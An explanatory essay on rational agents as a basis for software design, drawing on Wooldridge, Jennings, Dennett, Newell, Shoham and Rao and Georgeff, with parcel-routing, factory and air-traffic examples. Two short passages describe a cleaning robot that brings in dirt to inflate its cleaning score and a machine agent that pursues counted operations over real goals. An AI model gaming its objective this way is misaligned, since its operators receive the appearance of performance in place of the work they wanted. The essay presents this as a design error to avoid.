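# Rational agents as a basis for designing complex software

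## What is a rational agent?

In artificial intelligence and software engineering, a rational agent is a program that chooses the available action that best serves its goals, given what it believes about its environment. Economists and philosophers developed the idea to explain how people make choices. Since the 1980s, some AI researchers have applied it to software design, especially for software that manages large, changing systems such as air traffic, telephone networks or business workflows. They recommend building such software as a set of agents, each with its own information and goals, rather than as a single procedure whose author must foresee every situation.

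### What makes a program an agent

Researchers have never quite agreed on what "agent" means. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), an early survey of the field, repeats computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) adopts a definition that a growing number of researchers found useful, in which an agent is a self-contained computer system that sits in an environment and can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet the objectives its designers gave it. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect, including other agents.

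A warehouse program that decides which carrier should take each parcel is an example of an agent. Its environment contains the incoming orders and the carriers' prices, tracking messages and booking programs. It senses by reading messages and acts by making bookings.

The 1995 survey lists four properties that such a program needs:

- **Autonomy:** it controls its own internal state and its own behaviour, and runs without a person prompting each step.
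- **Reactivity:** it notices changes in its environment and responds while a response still matters.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative towards its objectives instead of only answering events.
- **Social ability:** it deals with other agents, and perhaps with people, by exchanging requests, bargaining or cooperating.

Jennings's word "flexible" covers reactivity and pro-activeness. Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, leaves the word out of its definition of an agent and keeps the term "intelligent agent" for systems that act flexibly. A thermostat therefore counts as an agent, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, and its action can fail if someone has left a door open. So does a small Unix program that shows an icon when its user has unread mail. Russell and Norvig (1995), in a chapter of their AI textbook also titled *Intelligent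 Agents*, go further and treat even a clock as a degenerate agent. They regard the concept as a tool for analysing systems, with no sharp line between agents and everything else. This view seems sensible, since calling a thermostat an agent adds little when two rules describe it completely. The term becomes useful only when a program has real choices to make.

### Agents and objects

Most programmers who met this idea in the 1990s already organised their code into objects, which bundle data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. Wooldridge admits that object-oriented programmers often see nothing new in agents. Agents and objects closely resemble each other, since both keep their own state and communicate by messages.

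Objects and agents differ in who decides whether an action happens. In a language such as Java, a programmer can make an object's data private, so that no other object can tamper with it. But some of its methods must be public for the object to be useful, and a public method runs whenever another object invokes it. An object therefore controls its state but not its behaviour. An agent can only ask another agent to act. If the warehouse program asks a carrier's agent to collect forty parcels on Friday, the carrier's agent may accept, decline or ask for more money. Wooldridge sums this up as "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money". *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, a later survey for software engineers by Wooldridge and Ciancarini, softens this to agents doing it "because they want to".

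When one team designs every object in a system, the objects can obey every request without harm because they all serve the same purpose. But unconditional obedience is a poor assumption when different companies own the parts.

A programmer can make an object behave like an agent by writing a test into a method so that it declines unwelcome calls. Wooldridge grants this but answers that the standard object model doesn't support it, so the programmer has to add the refusal by hand. Each agent also has its own thread of control, a sequence of instructions that keeps running whether or not anyone calls on it, while an ordinary object runs only when another object invokes it. Programmers do build "active objects" with their own threads, and Wooldridge concedes that these are essentially agents, though not necessarily flexible ones. Agents can be written in an object-oriented language such as Java,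 so the contrast concerns what a designer thinks about first rather than what a computer can be made to do.

A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents. Jennings argues that most problems call for one because control, points of view or interests are divided among several parties. *Foundations of Computational Agents* uses Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's example of a program that shops online for its owner. The program needs information about its owner's tastes and budget, and some about the rival bidders and shopkeepers' agents it will meet.

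### Programs that keep running while the world changes

A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, takes an input, computes an output and stops. Wooldridge calls such programs functional because their output is a mathematical function of their input. Each procedure in such a program is already written to achieve a goal. The programmer states a pre-condition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a post-condition, which the procedure guarantees when it ends.

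This works as long as nothing relevant changes while the procedure runs and the goal is still worth reaching when it finishes. Neither condition holds in a warehouse. Suppose the program books a carrier at noon. At two o'clock a flood closes the carrier's depot, and at three the customer cancels the order. A procedure written like a compiler would either crash or carry on and send the cancelled order to the closed depot.

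Software for such environments has to keep sensing and acting for as long as it runs. Wooldridge models this process as a history, in which the agent chooses an action based on the environment's states so far, the environment moves to one of several states that the action could produce, and the cycle repeats, usually without end. Since such a program may never produce a final output, an engineer has to judge it by the properties that hold in every possible history. If the agent controls a nuclear reactor, for instance, the reactor should not blow up in any of them.

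Combining reacting with following a plan is hard, though neither is hard by itself. An agent that drops its plan at every new message never delivers anything, and one that ignores messages carries out plans that no longer make sense. Much of the case for giving programs intentions grew out of this problem, which Wooldridge considered "essentially still open" in 1999.

### Expected utility

An agent that decides for itself needs some rule for deciding, and the standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that records how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view, which in practice means the point of view of the owner or designer who supplied the number. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it in a form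 equivalent to this:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Philosophers often interpret the probabilities as degrees of belief, which suits software because the agent's "belief" is the estimate it has stored.

Suppose the parcel router gains 10 when a parcel arrives on time and nothing when it is late. On the same scale, carrier A charges 6 and carrier B charges 2.

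| Carrier | Estimated chance of arriving on time | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| B, after a run of late parcels | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 |

With the original estimates, the router picks B, the less reliable carrier, because the saving outweighs the extra risk. When its estimate for B falls to 0.4, it picks A instead. The break-even estimate is 0.5, where both carriers are worth 3.

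Simpler rules do worse, as Parsons and Wooldridge explain in *An Introduction to Game Theory and Decision Theory*. A router that considered only the chance of success would always choose A, however high A's price. One that considered only the best possible outcome would always choose B, even if nine in ten of B's parcels came late, because an on-time delivery is worth 8 with B and only 4 with A.

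The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the value of an on-time delivery rises from 10 to 20, carrier A is worth 12 and carrier B is worth 10, so the choice switches to A, although the ranking of the four outcomes (each carrier on time or late) stays the same. A designer therefore needs to know how much better on-time delivery is than late delivery. Measuring the wrong thing is a worse mistake than getting the sizes wrong. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning robot whose designers score it by the amount of dirt it picks up. A clever robot would bring in dirt every morning and clean it up again to raise its score.

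A rational agent need not be selfish. In Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues (1998), *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*, the record of a panel discussion, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi insists that decision theory is an empty shell. It ranks actions by whatever motives the agent has, and a designer can include benevolence or concern for a group among them. Not all philosophers accept the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but describes four challenges to it, including imprecise probabilities. The router would face that challenge with a carrier it had never used, because any single probability it assigned would be a guess.

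### Rational does not mean right

Suppose the router sends a parcel with B based on its first estimates, which put the chance of a late delivery at four in ten. If the parcel comes late, the choice was still rational, because rationality depends on what the agent believed when it chose, not on the outcome.

Russell and Norvig give the example of a pedestrian who sees a friend across an empty street, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. Crossing was rational because the pedestrian could not have foreseen the accident. Steel armour would have made the pedestrian more successful but no more rational. Russell and Norvig also argue that an engineer could not build an agent that always did what turned out to be best, because that would require knowing the future.

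However, a lack of information does not always make a poor choice rational. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking does not know a truck is approaching, but looking was an available action, and a rational agent would have taken it. Likewise, the router can query a carrier before it books.

Russell and Norvig tie the ideal agent's choice to the evidence it has received and its built-in knowledge, whereas Wooldridge and Jennings tie rationality to the agent's beliefs, whatever they are. These standards give different answers if forty tracking messages show B running late but a bug keeps the router's estimate at 0.6. B is then the right choice given the router's beliefs, even though the evidence favors A. The belief-based standard is more useful to engineers, provided they check the beliefs separately, because it helps them locate the fault. Here the decision code is correct, and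 the code that reads tracking messages needs repair.

### Three sources of ideas

Engineers have drawn on three bodies of theory to build such agents. Decision theory, which supplies the formula above, covers a single decision-maker facing uncertainty. It fits the agent's situation so well that Parsons and Wooldridge were surprised that few agent systems made serious use of probability and utility.

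The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. An agent's state consists of beliefs about the world, desires for certain outcomes, and intentions, which are courses of action it has committed to. The router might believe that B is usually punctual, desire that a parcel arrive by Friday, and intend to send it with B until it has reason to drop that plan. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) made the best-known case for the model to software builders, using as its example an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport.

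Game theory covers choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. If carriers set their prices in response to the router's bookings, the router has to account for the carriers' reasoning as well as the weather. Parsons and Wooldridge describe decision theory as the special case of a game against nature, an opponent that acts at random.

### The thesis and the objection

Jennings hypothesizes that agent-oriented approaches can significantly improve engineers' ability to model, design and build complex, distributed software. Rao and Georgeff had already argued that conventional techniques make systems such as air-traffic management very hard and expensive to build, verify and maintain. Jennings acknowledges that in 2000 no measurements showed that agents beat other methods on productivity or reliability, so the argument had to be qualitative, but adds that rival methods had no such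 data either.

The main objection is that rationality is too ideal a standard for a real program. Choosing between two carriers for one parcel is easy, but a thousand parcels and fifty carriers allow 50 to the power 1,000 different assignments, a number with about 1,700 digits, and prices and roads change while the program searches. Clever algorithms avoid checking most of those assignments, but uncertainty about each delivery makes the problem harder again. *What Is AI?*, the opening section of the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, says the rational-agent approach has prevailed through most of AI's history, but concedes that always taking the best action is "not feasible in complex environments". It argues that perfect rationality is still often a good starting point for analysis. Whether that is enough for an engineer depends on how far the real program falls short of the ideal.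 If nobody can say how far, or in which situations, calling the program rational is of little use to the people who must rely on it.

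## What does a designer gain by treating parts of a system as agents?

Calling a program rational helps an engineer only if it lets the engineer predict what the program will do. Engineers of large systems need such predictions all the time. Whoever writes the parcel router, for example, has to anticipate how the carriers' booking programs will respond, usually without being able to read their code. From the 1970s onwards, philosophers and AI researchers argued that beliefs and goals make a good vocabulary for describing complicated machines, whether or not the machines have minds. Jennings later argued that agents also make good units into which to divide a system. These two claims are independent, since a designer could describe one huge program by its beliefs, or split a system into negotiating parts without mentioning beliefs.

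### Predicting a machine from what it knows and wants

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, a person traces the electrical state of the hardware forward by the laws of physics, which would work in principle but involves far too many variables. From the design stance, a person follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as intended. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer had, and to expect that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which a person predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it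 and assuming that it acts rationally on them.

The same method works for the router. Someone who knows its estimates for the two carriers, and what it gains and pays, can predict that it will book B without knowing anything about its programming language or search algorithm.

Predictions that treat a machine as rational are fragile, as Dennett admits, because they assume that the machine is working and well designed. Someone predicting a chess machine's moves may be wrong about what it knows, find several moves equally good, or play worse chess than the machine does. When a prediction fails, people usually suspect that the other party lacked some information or had other priorities before they doubt its rationality. This habit is risky, because anyone who invents enough beliefs can make almost any behaviour look rational. Unlike a chess opponent, an engineer can guard against this by opening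 the program and checking which estimates it stores.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that describing a program in terms of beliefs can be useful even to someone who has the complete listing and could in principle find out everything the program will do by simulating it. The listing does not show what state the program is in at a given moment. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and it needs a model of the environment, which may not be available. No finite number of simulations can establish a general statement, such as that the router never books a carrier it believes to be closed. The difference between two versions of a program may also be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

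McCarthy's most practical reason is that other people may find a program easier to debug in terms of beliefs and goals than from its code, because the designer probably had something like these in mind when writing it. They can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough code to find out how the program stores that belief and what produced it. The router has a fault of this kind, since a bug kept its estimate for B too high.

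According to McCarthy, it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful to say so if it helps people understand the machine, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs is easiest for machines that people understand well, such as thermostats, but most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely.

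He also noticed that beliefs and goals differ from the other layers of description in computing. A programmer can ignore transistors completely, because the values at the higher level determine everything that happens there. Beliefs and goals do not determine everything a program will do, even when the underlying program is deterministic.

### The knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, Allen Newell (1980), one of the founders of AI, tried to say exactly what a description of a system as an agent contains. Engineers already describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the symbols that programs manipulate. Newell proposed adding a knowledge level above these, at which a system consists of a body that can act, some goals and some knowledge. One law, which he called the principle of rationality, connects them. It states that an agent that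 knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals selects that action.

A knowledge-level description of an agent leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge or reasons with it. Newell defined the knowledge level so that an observer could predict the agent's behavior without knowing its internal workings. He pointed out that this suits designers of AI systems, since those workings do not exist yet. For designers, the description specifies what the program should be able to do with what it knows, and the programmer chooses the data structures.

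The principle is much weaker than maximising expected utility. Suppose the router has the goal of delivering a parcel by Friday and knows that both carriers can manage it. The principle selects both carriers. If the router also has the goal of spending little, one of Newell's supplementary rules favours actions that serve both goals, so the router books B, the cheaper carrier. If only A can deliver by Friday, no action serves both goals, and the rules do not determine which carrier to book.

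When an agent's goals and knowledge don't determine a single action, a designer can add preferences and probabilities. Newell considered this and concluded that no such extension would settle every case. A complete table of preferences does produce a definite choice, but he thought that using one abandoned the approach, because the choices then come directly from the table instead of from the agent's knowledge of which actions serve its goals. This objection matters more to a psychologist than to an engineer, who may be happy to write the table but still has to find the numbers for it.

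Newell illustrated the limit with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he would marry. An observer who knew everything the princess knew and wanted still could not say which door she would choose. Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that it cannot predict whole ranges of behaviour. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but poorly for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

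Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical decision, neither right nor wrong in itself, whereas Newell insisted that the levels exist in the world as much as anything does. Nobody can take an arbitrary electronic circuit and describe it as a set of logic gates; engineers have to build the circuit so that the description holds. If Newell is right, a program likewise has a knowledge-level description only when someone has built it to use what it knows in pursuit of its goals. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, calls a system predictable at the knowledge level if the principle of rationality can predict its behaviour. For an engineer, whether a program meets this definition is a better question than whether it "really" has beliefs.

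### The light switch

Describing a system as an agent can be consistent and still useless. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, gives the example of a light switch. One can treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current and does so exactly when it believes that people want it to. People tell it what they want by flicking it. This account fits everything a working switch does, but it adds nothing useful, because everyone already has a simpler mechanical one.

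Shoham raises a possible objection to his own project. Scientists replaced theological explanations with mathematical ones as they learned more, and small children who say that the clouds follow them around grow out of it. Perhaps people likewise attribute beliefs and goals to a machine only until they understand it. Wooldridge and Jennings accept that people need such explanations less as they learn more about a system, but argue that even someone with a complete technical description of a computer would not use it to explain why a menu appears when a user clicks on an icon, because the explanation would be too long to be practical.

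The light switch shows why a designer shouldn't make everything an agent. A sensor that reports whether a conveyor belt is moving, for example, has no choices to make. Wooldridge and Ciancarini also note that designers typically assume an agent has the computing resources of an operating-system process, or at least its own thread, so a system with millions of objects will have far fewer agents. They compare the purist who wants only agents with the designers of pure object-oriented languages, who made even whole numbers into objects. Java's designers instead treated numbers as plain data because that was more efficient.

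### Is this anthropomorphism?

Dennett defends talk of what a machine believes as "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" against the complaint that it attributes human qualities to something that lacks them. He imagines travellers who predict the behaviour of unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet by working out what the creatures need and what they can sense. The travellers use only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and do not have to suppose that the creatures feel pleasure or share any human outlook. Dennett also thinks the choice of words does not matter, because someone who prefers "information store" and "goal specification" to "belief" and "desire" will do the same calculation and reach the same prediction.

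Engineers have more reason to worry that mental terms are empty labels. Naming a variable "belief" changes nothing about the program, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned his colleagues against such labels. Shoham agrees. If the labels were arbitrary, a programmer could swap "belief" with "commitment", or call them F112 and F358. He therefore asks for three things before anyone uses a mental term: a precise theory of it that roughly matches ordinary usage, a demonstration that the component obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory is useful for analysing or designing the machine.

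A model case comes from distributed computing. Engineers who reasoned informally about network protocols tended to say things like "B will not send the next message, because B knows that A does not yet know the network is back up". Researchers then defined "knows" in terms of the possible states of the processors, showed that the definition obeyed the laws of a standard logic of knowledge, and used it to prove properties of protocols. They could have replaced the word with statements about processor states, but those statements would have been complicated and hard to reason with.

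The router's estimate for B passes an informal version of Shoham's test if tracking messages change it and bookings depend on it. A field called "belief" fails if no other code reads it.

### From describing agents to specifying them

In Dennett's chess example, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, which explains the machine by its beliefs and desires, while the person redesigning it takes the design stance. A software designer can use both stances, because nobody designs the whole of a large system at once. The programmer of a welding robot is an outsider to every other program in the plant, as the other programmers are to the robot. Each of them has to know how a neighbouring program will respond to a request, preferably without studying its code.

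Shoham went further and built the vocabulary into the programming language. In agent-oriented programming, an agent's state always consists of components such as beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and its messages come in fixed types such as informing, requesting, promising and declining. The language also imposes constraints, such as honesty and consistency, that ordinary object-oriented languages do not.

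Shoham imagines a car plant where Alfred handles regular orders, Brenda handles special ones, and both need a welding robot named Calvin. In the morning, Calvin promises Alfred to weld ten car bodies that day. When Brenda later asks Calvin to promise her four special cars, it declines because six of Alfred's are still waiting and the two promises would conflict. Brenda asks Alfred to release Calvin, and he refuses. She then appeals to the plant's coordinating program, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. Without a record of its commitments, Calvin could not detect the conflict or explain it, and nobody could ask Alfred to release it. Shoham meant the story to illustrate future applications. The simple language he had implemented by then could handle a smaller example, in which a program books airline seats and asks a supervisor for permission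 to double-book.

Describing parts of a system in terms of beliefs and intentions lets a designer specify what a part should achieve without specifying how. Wooldridge and Ciancarini give the example of a process control system with two agents, i and j. If i believes that valve 32 is open, then i should intend that j believe this too. The rule does not mention messages, so i might send one to j or ask a third agent to pass the news on. Wooldridge and Ciancarini expect i to act on the intention as a rational agent would.

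An ordinary program might be instructed to send j a message whenever valve 32 opens. If the network loses the message, the program has still done everything it was told to do. Under the rule about intentions, agent i still has work to do as long as it has reason to think j does not know that the valve has opened. If i knows that an operator has already told j, it does not need to do anything. The rule covers both situations, so the designer does not have to list them.

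The wording also helps engineers locate faults. The rule depends on what i believes, so if a stuck sensor makes i believe that the valve is shut, i breaks no rule by staying silent, and the engineer should inspect the sensor.

The word "intend" constrains an implementation only if everybody agrees on what an agent with an intention has to do. The rule also gives i no deadline, so a safety engineer who needs j to know within two seconds would have to add one, and might want to dictate the means as well. Wooldridge and Ciancarini regard leaving the "how" open as a virtue in any specification language, so this benefit isn't unique to agents. They also report that comparatively few people had seriously tried to specify real agent systems in logics of this kind.

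### Dividing the system

None of this shows where one agent should end and the next begin, or why there should be several. Jennings makes that part of the case and proposes two hypotheses. The adequacy hypothesis is that agents significantly improve the engineering of complex, distributed software, and the establishment hypothesis is that the approach will also succeed as a mainstream way of engineering software. He thought that existing methods fixed the interactions between components too rigidly and gave designers too few ways to represent how a system is organised.

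He has no measurements, so he argues from how well agents fit complex systems. He takes his description of those systems from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, and his list of tools for handling complexity from Grady Booch, a leading figure in object-oriented design. If agents supply those tools in a form that suits such systems, he counts that as evidence for the approach.

Simon describes complex systems as hierarchies, with subsystems inside subsystems. Components interact more predictably within a subsystem than between subsystems, and typically at least ten times as often, so designers can treat subsystems as almost independent. What counts as a basic component depends on the observer, so a lorry may be a single item to a dispatcher but a large assembly to a mechanic. Complex systems develop faster when they pass through stable intermediate forms, as when engineers build subassemblies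 that work on their own.

| Booch's tool | What it has to cope with | What agents offer |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: dividing a problem into parts that people can work on almost separately | Nearly independent subsystems, with some links that nobody can foresee | Each agent controls its own actions and decides at run time whom to deal with |
| Abstraction: using a simplified model that keeps only the relevant details | Subsystems, their components and the dealings between them | Organisations, agents, and cooperation or negotiation |
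| Organisation: defining and managing relationships among the parts | Relationships that change, and groups that others need to treat as one unit | Agents that form groups, deal with others as a group, and disband |

The most convincing argument for agents concerns decomposition, or how a designer divides a system into parts. A designer can't list every interaction in advance if nobody can foresee when or why they will occur, so the components need some ability to decide when and with whom to interact. Moving control into the components also removes the need for central code to determine when each one should act.

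The match on abstraction is less decisive. Jennings argues that the best models use the terms in which people already think about the problem, and he quotes Booch describing the world as a set of autonomous agents that collaborate. But Booch wrote that in a book on object-oriented design, so programmers can evidently think in terms of agents and then write objects. Jennings himself expects people to keep building agents out of objects. A match also shows only that agents suit complex systems, not how much better they suit them than other methods do.

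### A factory without a daily schedule

The most concrete support comes from a factory that makes goods to order, such as cars built to each customer's specification. In the version Jennings describes, three kinds of basic part, A, B and C, pass through nine machines. Machine M1, for example, works only on A parts, while M5 joins an A part to a B part. Some operations, including the joining at M5, may fail, and the plant then has to repeat them.

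The industry's standard method is to draw up one schedule for the whole plant, usually covering a day. It sets when each part leaves the store, which machines it visits and what each machine does to it. Plants rarely keep to the schedule, because machines break down and operations fail or take longer than expected. The controller must then either go to the effort of drawing up a new one or use the old one as an approximate guide.

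In the agent version, every part and every machine has its own agent. A part's agent aims to reach the end of the line with a given set of operations done. A machine's agent aims to maximise the machine's throughput, and it decides which parts to accept and in what order.

An A part's agent first negotiates with M1's agent for a place in the queue. The part then has to meet a B part at M5, so the agents for the two parts agree on a time. If the work at M1 overruns by twenty minutes, the A part's agent informs the B part's agent and they agree on a later time, so M5 can take other work in the meantime and nobody has to recalculate the day's schedule. Once M5 has joined the two parts, the machines further down the line handle them as one unit. If a faulty operation ruins one of the parts, the agents for the remaining parts negotiate to find a replacement.

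Jennings reports that several organisations had deployed systems of this kind and credits the systems with higher throughput and greater robustness to failure, but he gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because the agents that first detect local conditions make the decisions that depend on them.

He doesn't mention that on a day when nothing goes wrong, an optimal schedule for the whole plant would do at least as well as anything the agents could arrange piece by piece. The advantage of agents therefore grows as disturbances become more common. The designer also has to choose the agents' objectives carefully. If "throughput" means the number of operations finished, M5's agent will take four ten-minute jobs before one forty-minute job, even when the car that needs the long job is due first. Because the plant sells cars, rewarding operations is the same mistake that was made with the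 cleaning robot that brings in dirt.

### How the Contract Net hands out work

The part agents need some procedure for choosing among machines. A widely used one is the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith and Randall Davis developed around 1980. It has three steps:

1. An agent with a task to hand out announces it to the agents that it believes can do it. For this task it plays the role of manager.
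2. Agents that are interested reply with bids.
3. The manager gives the task to the agent with the best bid, which becomes the contractor.

Suppose the factory buys a new machine, M10, that can join parts as M5 does. An A part and a B part are ready, and one of their agents announces the job. M5 has thirty minutes of work waiting and needs ten for the join, so its agent bids forty minutes. M10 has fifteen minutes of work waiting and also needs ten, so its agent bids twenty-five. M1 cannot join parts, so its agent does not bid, and the job goes to M10. If M10 breaks down before starting the job, the manager announces it again and M5 wins it. M10 begins to receive work as soon as its agent starts answering announcements, even though the part agents contain no code about M10.

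This works smoothly because one company owns every machine and nobody gains by sending a false bid. Agents that serve different owners need rules that account for dishonesty, as the rules of some auctions do.

Old software can be included too. Jennings describes putting a wrapper around an existing program to translate agents' requests into calls the program can handle, and the program's requests into messages to agents. Other agents can then interact with the program as they would with any agent. A company can therefore start by connecting the software it already has and add purpose-built agents later, with a working system at every stage.

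Such gradual adoption supports his establishment hypothesis, and he argues that the history of programming does too. Languages have moved away from describing how the machine works and towards describing the problem. Their building blocks have also come to encapsulate more, and an agent encapsulates the choice of action as well as data and behaviour. He adds that no single organisation controls all the software on open networks such as the Internet, so designers have little choice but to build components that can interact with unfamiliar software.

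### What rationality adds

Very little in the factory requires a rational agent. M10's agent could add two numbers to get its bid, and a part's agent could pick the smallest bid. The benefits Jennings lists come from local control and from interactions the agents settle at run time. His definition of an agent requires autonomy and flexibility but does not mention rationality. A sceptic could accept his whole argument and still build the factory from simple programs that follow a well-designed protocol.

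People who write neighbouring programs can predict what a rational agent will do from its aims and information, without reading its code. Suppose the team responsible for the part agents wants to know whether M10 will sit idle while it waits for a large job due in an hour. If M10's agent reliably does what maximises throughput, given what it knows, the team can work out that it will fit in small jobs first. If the agent is a collection of special cases, the team has to read them, and reread them after every update. Predictions based on M10's aims still hold if its owners replace the scheduling algorithm completely, as long as the aims and the information stay the same.

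Jennings says that agents interact at the knowledge level, in terms of who should pursue which goals and when. Newell's principle of rationality would let a designer draw conclusions from such descriptions, but the limits Newell found apply in the factory too. If two jobs serve M10's aims equally well, a designer cannot tell from those aims which it will choose. Prediction also requires knowing what the agent knows. M10's agent may turn down a job because it has learned that maintenance starts at four, and a programmer who hasn't heard about the maintenance will think the agent has made a mistake.

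No measurements separate the value of rationality from the value of autonomy. Jennings bases his argument on more than a decade of building agent systems for industry, and the systems he cites had both properties. The factory example therefore supports decentralised control much more strongly than it supports having each controller reason about goals.

### Interactions that nobody planned

Jennings regards two drawbacks as inherent in the approach. First, nobody can predict the pattern of interactions, because agents decide at run time which of their objectives require interaction, with whom and when. The outcome of a single request is also uncertain, since the other agent may grant it, refuse it or bargain over it. Second, the system has emergent behaviour, which people cannot work out from the behaviour of its parts taken separately.

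Rationality makes single agents easier to predict, but that may not be enough to predict how they behave together. Suppose that in a Contract Net, three pairs of parts need joining and their agents announce the jobs at the same moment. M10's agent has not yet won any of them, so it truthfully bids 25 minutes for each. M5's bid is 40 minutes, so all three agents choose M10. The jobs finish after 25, 35 and 45 minutes, although the last would have finished after 40 on M5. Every agent made the best choice on the information it had, and a designer could have predicted each choice, but the delay appears only when someone considers all three jobs together.

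Emergence is harmless in some applications, and in a simulation of a society or market, unexpected collective behaviour may make the model more accurate. In a factory it is usually a nuisance, and Jennings describes several ways to contain it. Designers can choose interaction protocols they can analyse mathematically, sometimes using mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants. They can also fix how the agents are organised in advance, or limit what agents may ask of each other.

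Gaia, a design method that Wooldridge and Ciancarini describe, helps designers decide how to organise a system. They first define a set of roles, much as a company has a president and sales staff, and then decide which agents will fill them. Each role has responsibilities, permissions to use certain information, and a list of the protocols it may use to interact with other roles. A seller, for instance, might be allowed to run only two kinds of auction.

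Jennings concedes that all such restrictions limit the power of the approach. For example, M10's agent could be limited to one open bid at a time, so that no two managers count on the same slot. This makes the system easier to predict, but the agents for the second pair of parts then receive a bid only from M5, and their job finishes after 40 minutes when M10 could have finished it in 35.

In the longer term, Jennings hoped for something better than restrictions, and proposed a "social level" above Newell's knowledge level. It would describe an organisation by its agents, the channels between them, their dependencies on one another and their relationships, so that people could predict the behaviour of the whole without studying each agent's internals. It replaces the principle of rationality with "organisational rationality", which covers how far, and when, agents keep to their roles and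 obligations. Jennings called the proposal preliminary. Newell's principle specifies which action an agent will select, but organisational rationality only identifies what a designer would need to know about a group of agents. It gives no rule for working that out, so it could not have predicted the queue at M10 either.

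## Why would a program need beliefs, goals and intentions?

An engineer can describe a program by its beliefs and goals even if the program stores nothing under those names. In the belief-desire-intention model, the program explicitly stores its beliefs, desires and intentions. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff argued that for some jobs a designer has little choice but to store them. They took one such job, managing the aircraft arriving at an airport, and worked out what a program must remember to do it.

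### What arriving aircraft demand of a program

The program estimates when each aircraft will arrive, works out the best landing order, gives each aircraft a landing time, instructs the pilots and checks whether they keep to their times. Rao and Georgeff list six characteristics of this job, which they say a wide class of real-time applications shares.

| Characteristic | Example at the airport |
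|---|---|
| 1. The environment can develop in many ways | The wind shifts, or conditions on the runway change |
| 2. The program can act in many ways | It can ask an aircraft to change speed, fly a longer or shorter path, or hold |
| 3. The program has many objectives at once, and they may conflict | Land flight QF001 at 19:00, land QF003 at 19:01, and use the runway as fully as possible |
| 4. The best action depends on the environment, not on the program's internal state | Whether an aircraft should slow down depends on the wind and the other aircraft |
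| 5. The program can sense only part of the environment at a time | Some aircraft report the wind, at some places and some times |
| 6. The environment can change about as fast as the program calculates and acts | The wind shifts while the program is working out the landing order, or while an aircraft is flying to the runway |

Rao and Georgeff picture the future as a branching tree because both the program and its environment have several possible next moves. The program chooses the branch at some points, and the environment determines it at others. The program therefore needs a selection function, a procedure that picks actions from those available, and the designer has to decide what information to give that function.

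Beliefs are the easiest to justify. The right instruction depends on the wind, and no single reading shows the wind along the whole approach. If one aircraft reports the wind at 19:00 and another reports from ten miles away at 19:02, the program has to keep the first report to combine them. It therefore needs a stored picture of its environment that it updates after each reading. Rao and Georgeff call this picture "beliefs" instead of "knowledge" because it may be wrong, for example if a sensor is less accurate than the designers assumed. The program can store its beliefs as a variable, a database or a set of logical statements.

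The selection function also needs the program's objectives and the value of each. The case for storing them is weaker, and Rao and Georgeff admit that a program could generate its objectives again whenever it needed them. Georgeff gave a better reason for storing them in a later panel discussion, which he, Pell and colleagues published in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*. An ordinary subroutine keeps no record of why it is running, so if it fails, the program cannot try another way to reach the same goal unless a programmer has written the recovery. A program that has stored the objective of landing QF001 at 19:00 can try a shorter flight path if changing the aircraft's speed doesn't work.

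### Choosing again or carrying on

A program can maximise expected utility with only beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff argue that it also needs intentions because its environment can change before it finishes choosing or carrying out an action. A designer can reduce the risk of a change during selection by using a faster, rougher selection function. If the environment changes while the program is acting, decision theory requires it to choose again, whereas a conventional program runs to the end without checking whether its task is still worth doing.

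Suppose a program takes twenty seconds to work out a landing order for aircraft, and the wind changes every fifteen. If it starts again after every change, it will never finish, but if it never revises a finished order, it will go on directing aircraft towards landing times they can no longer meet.

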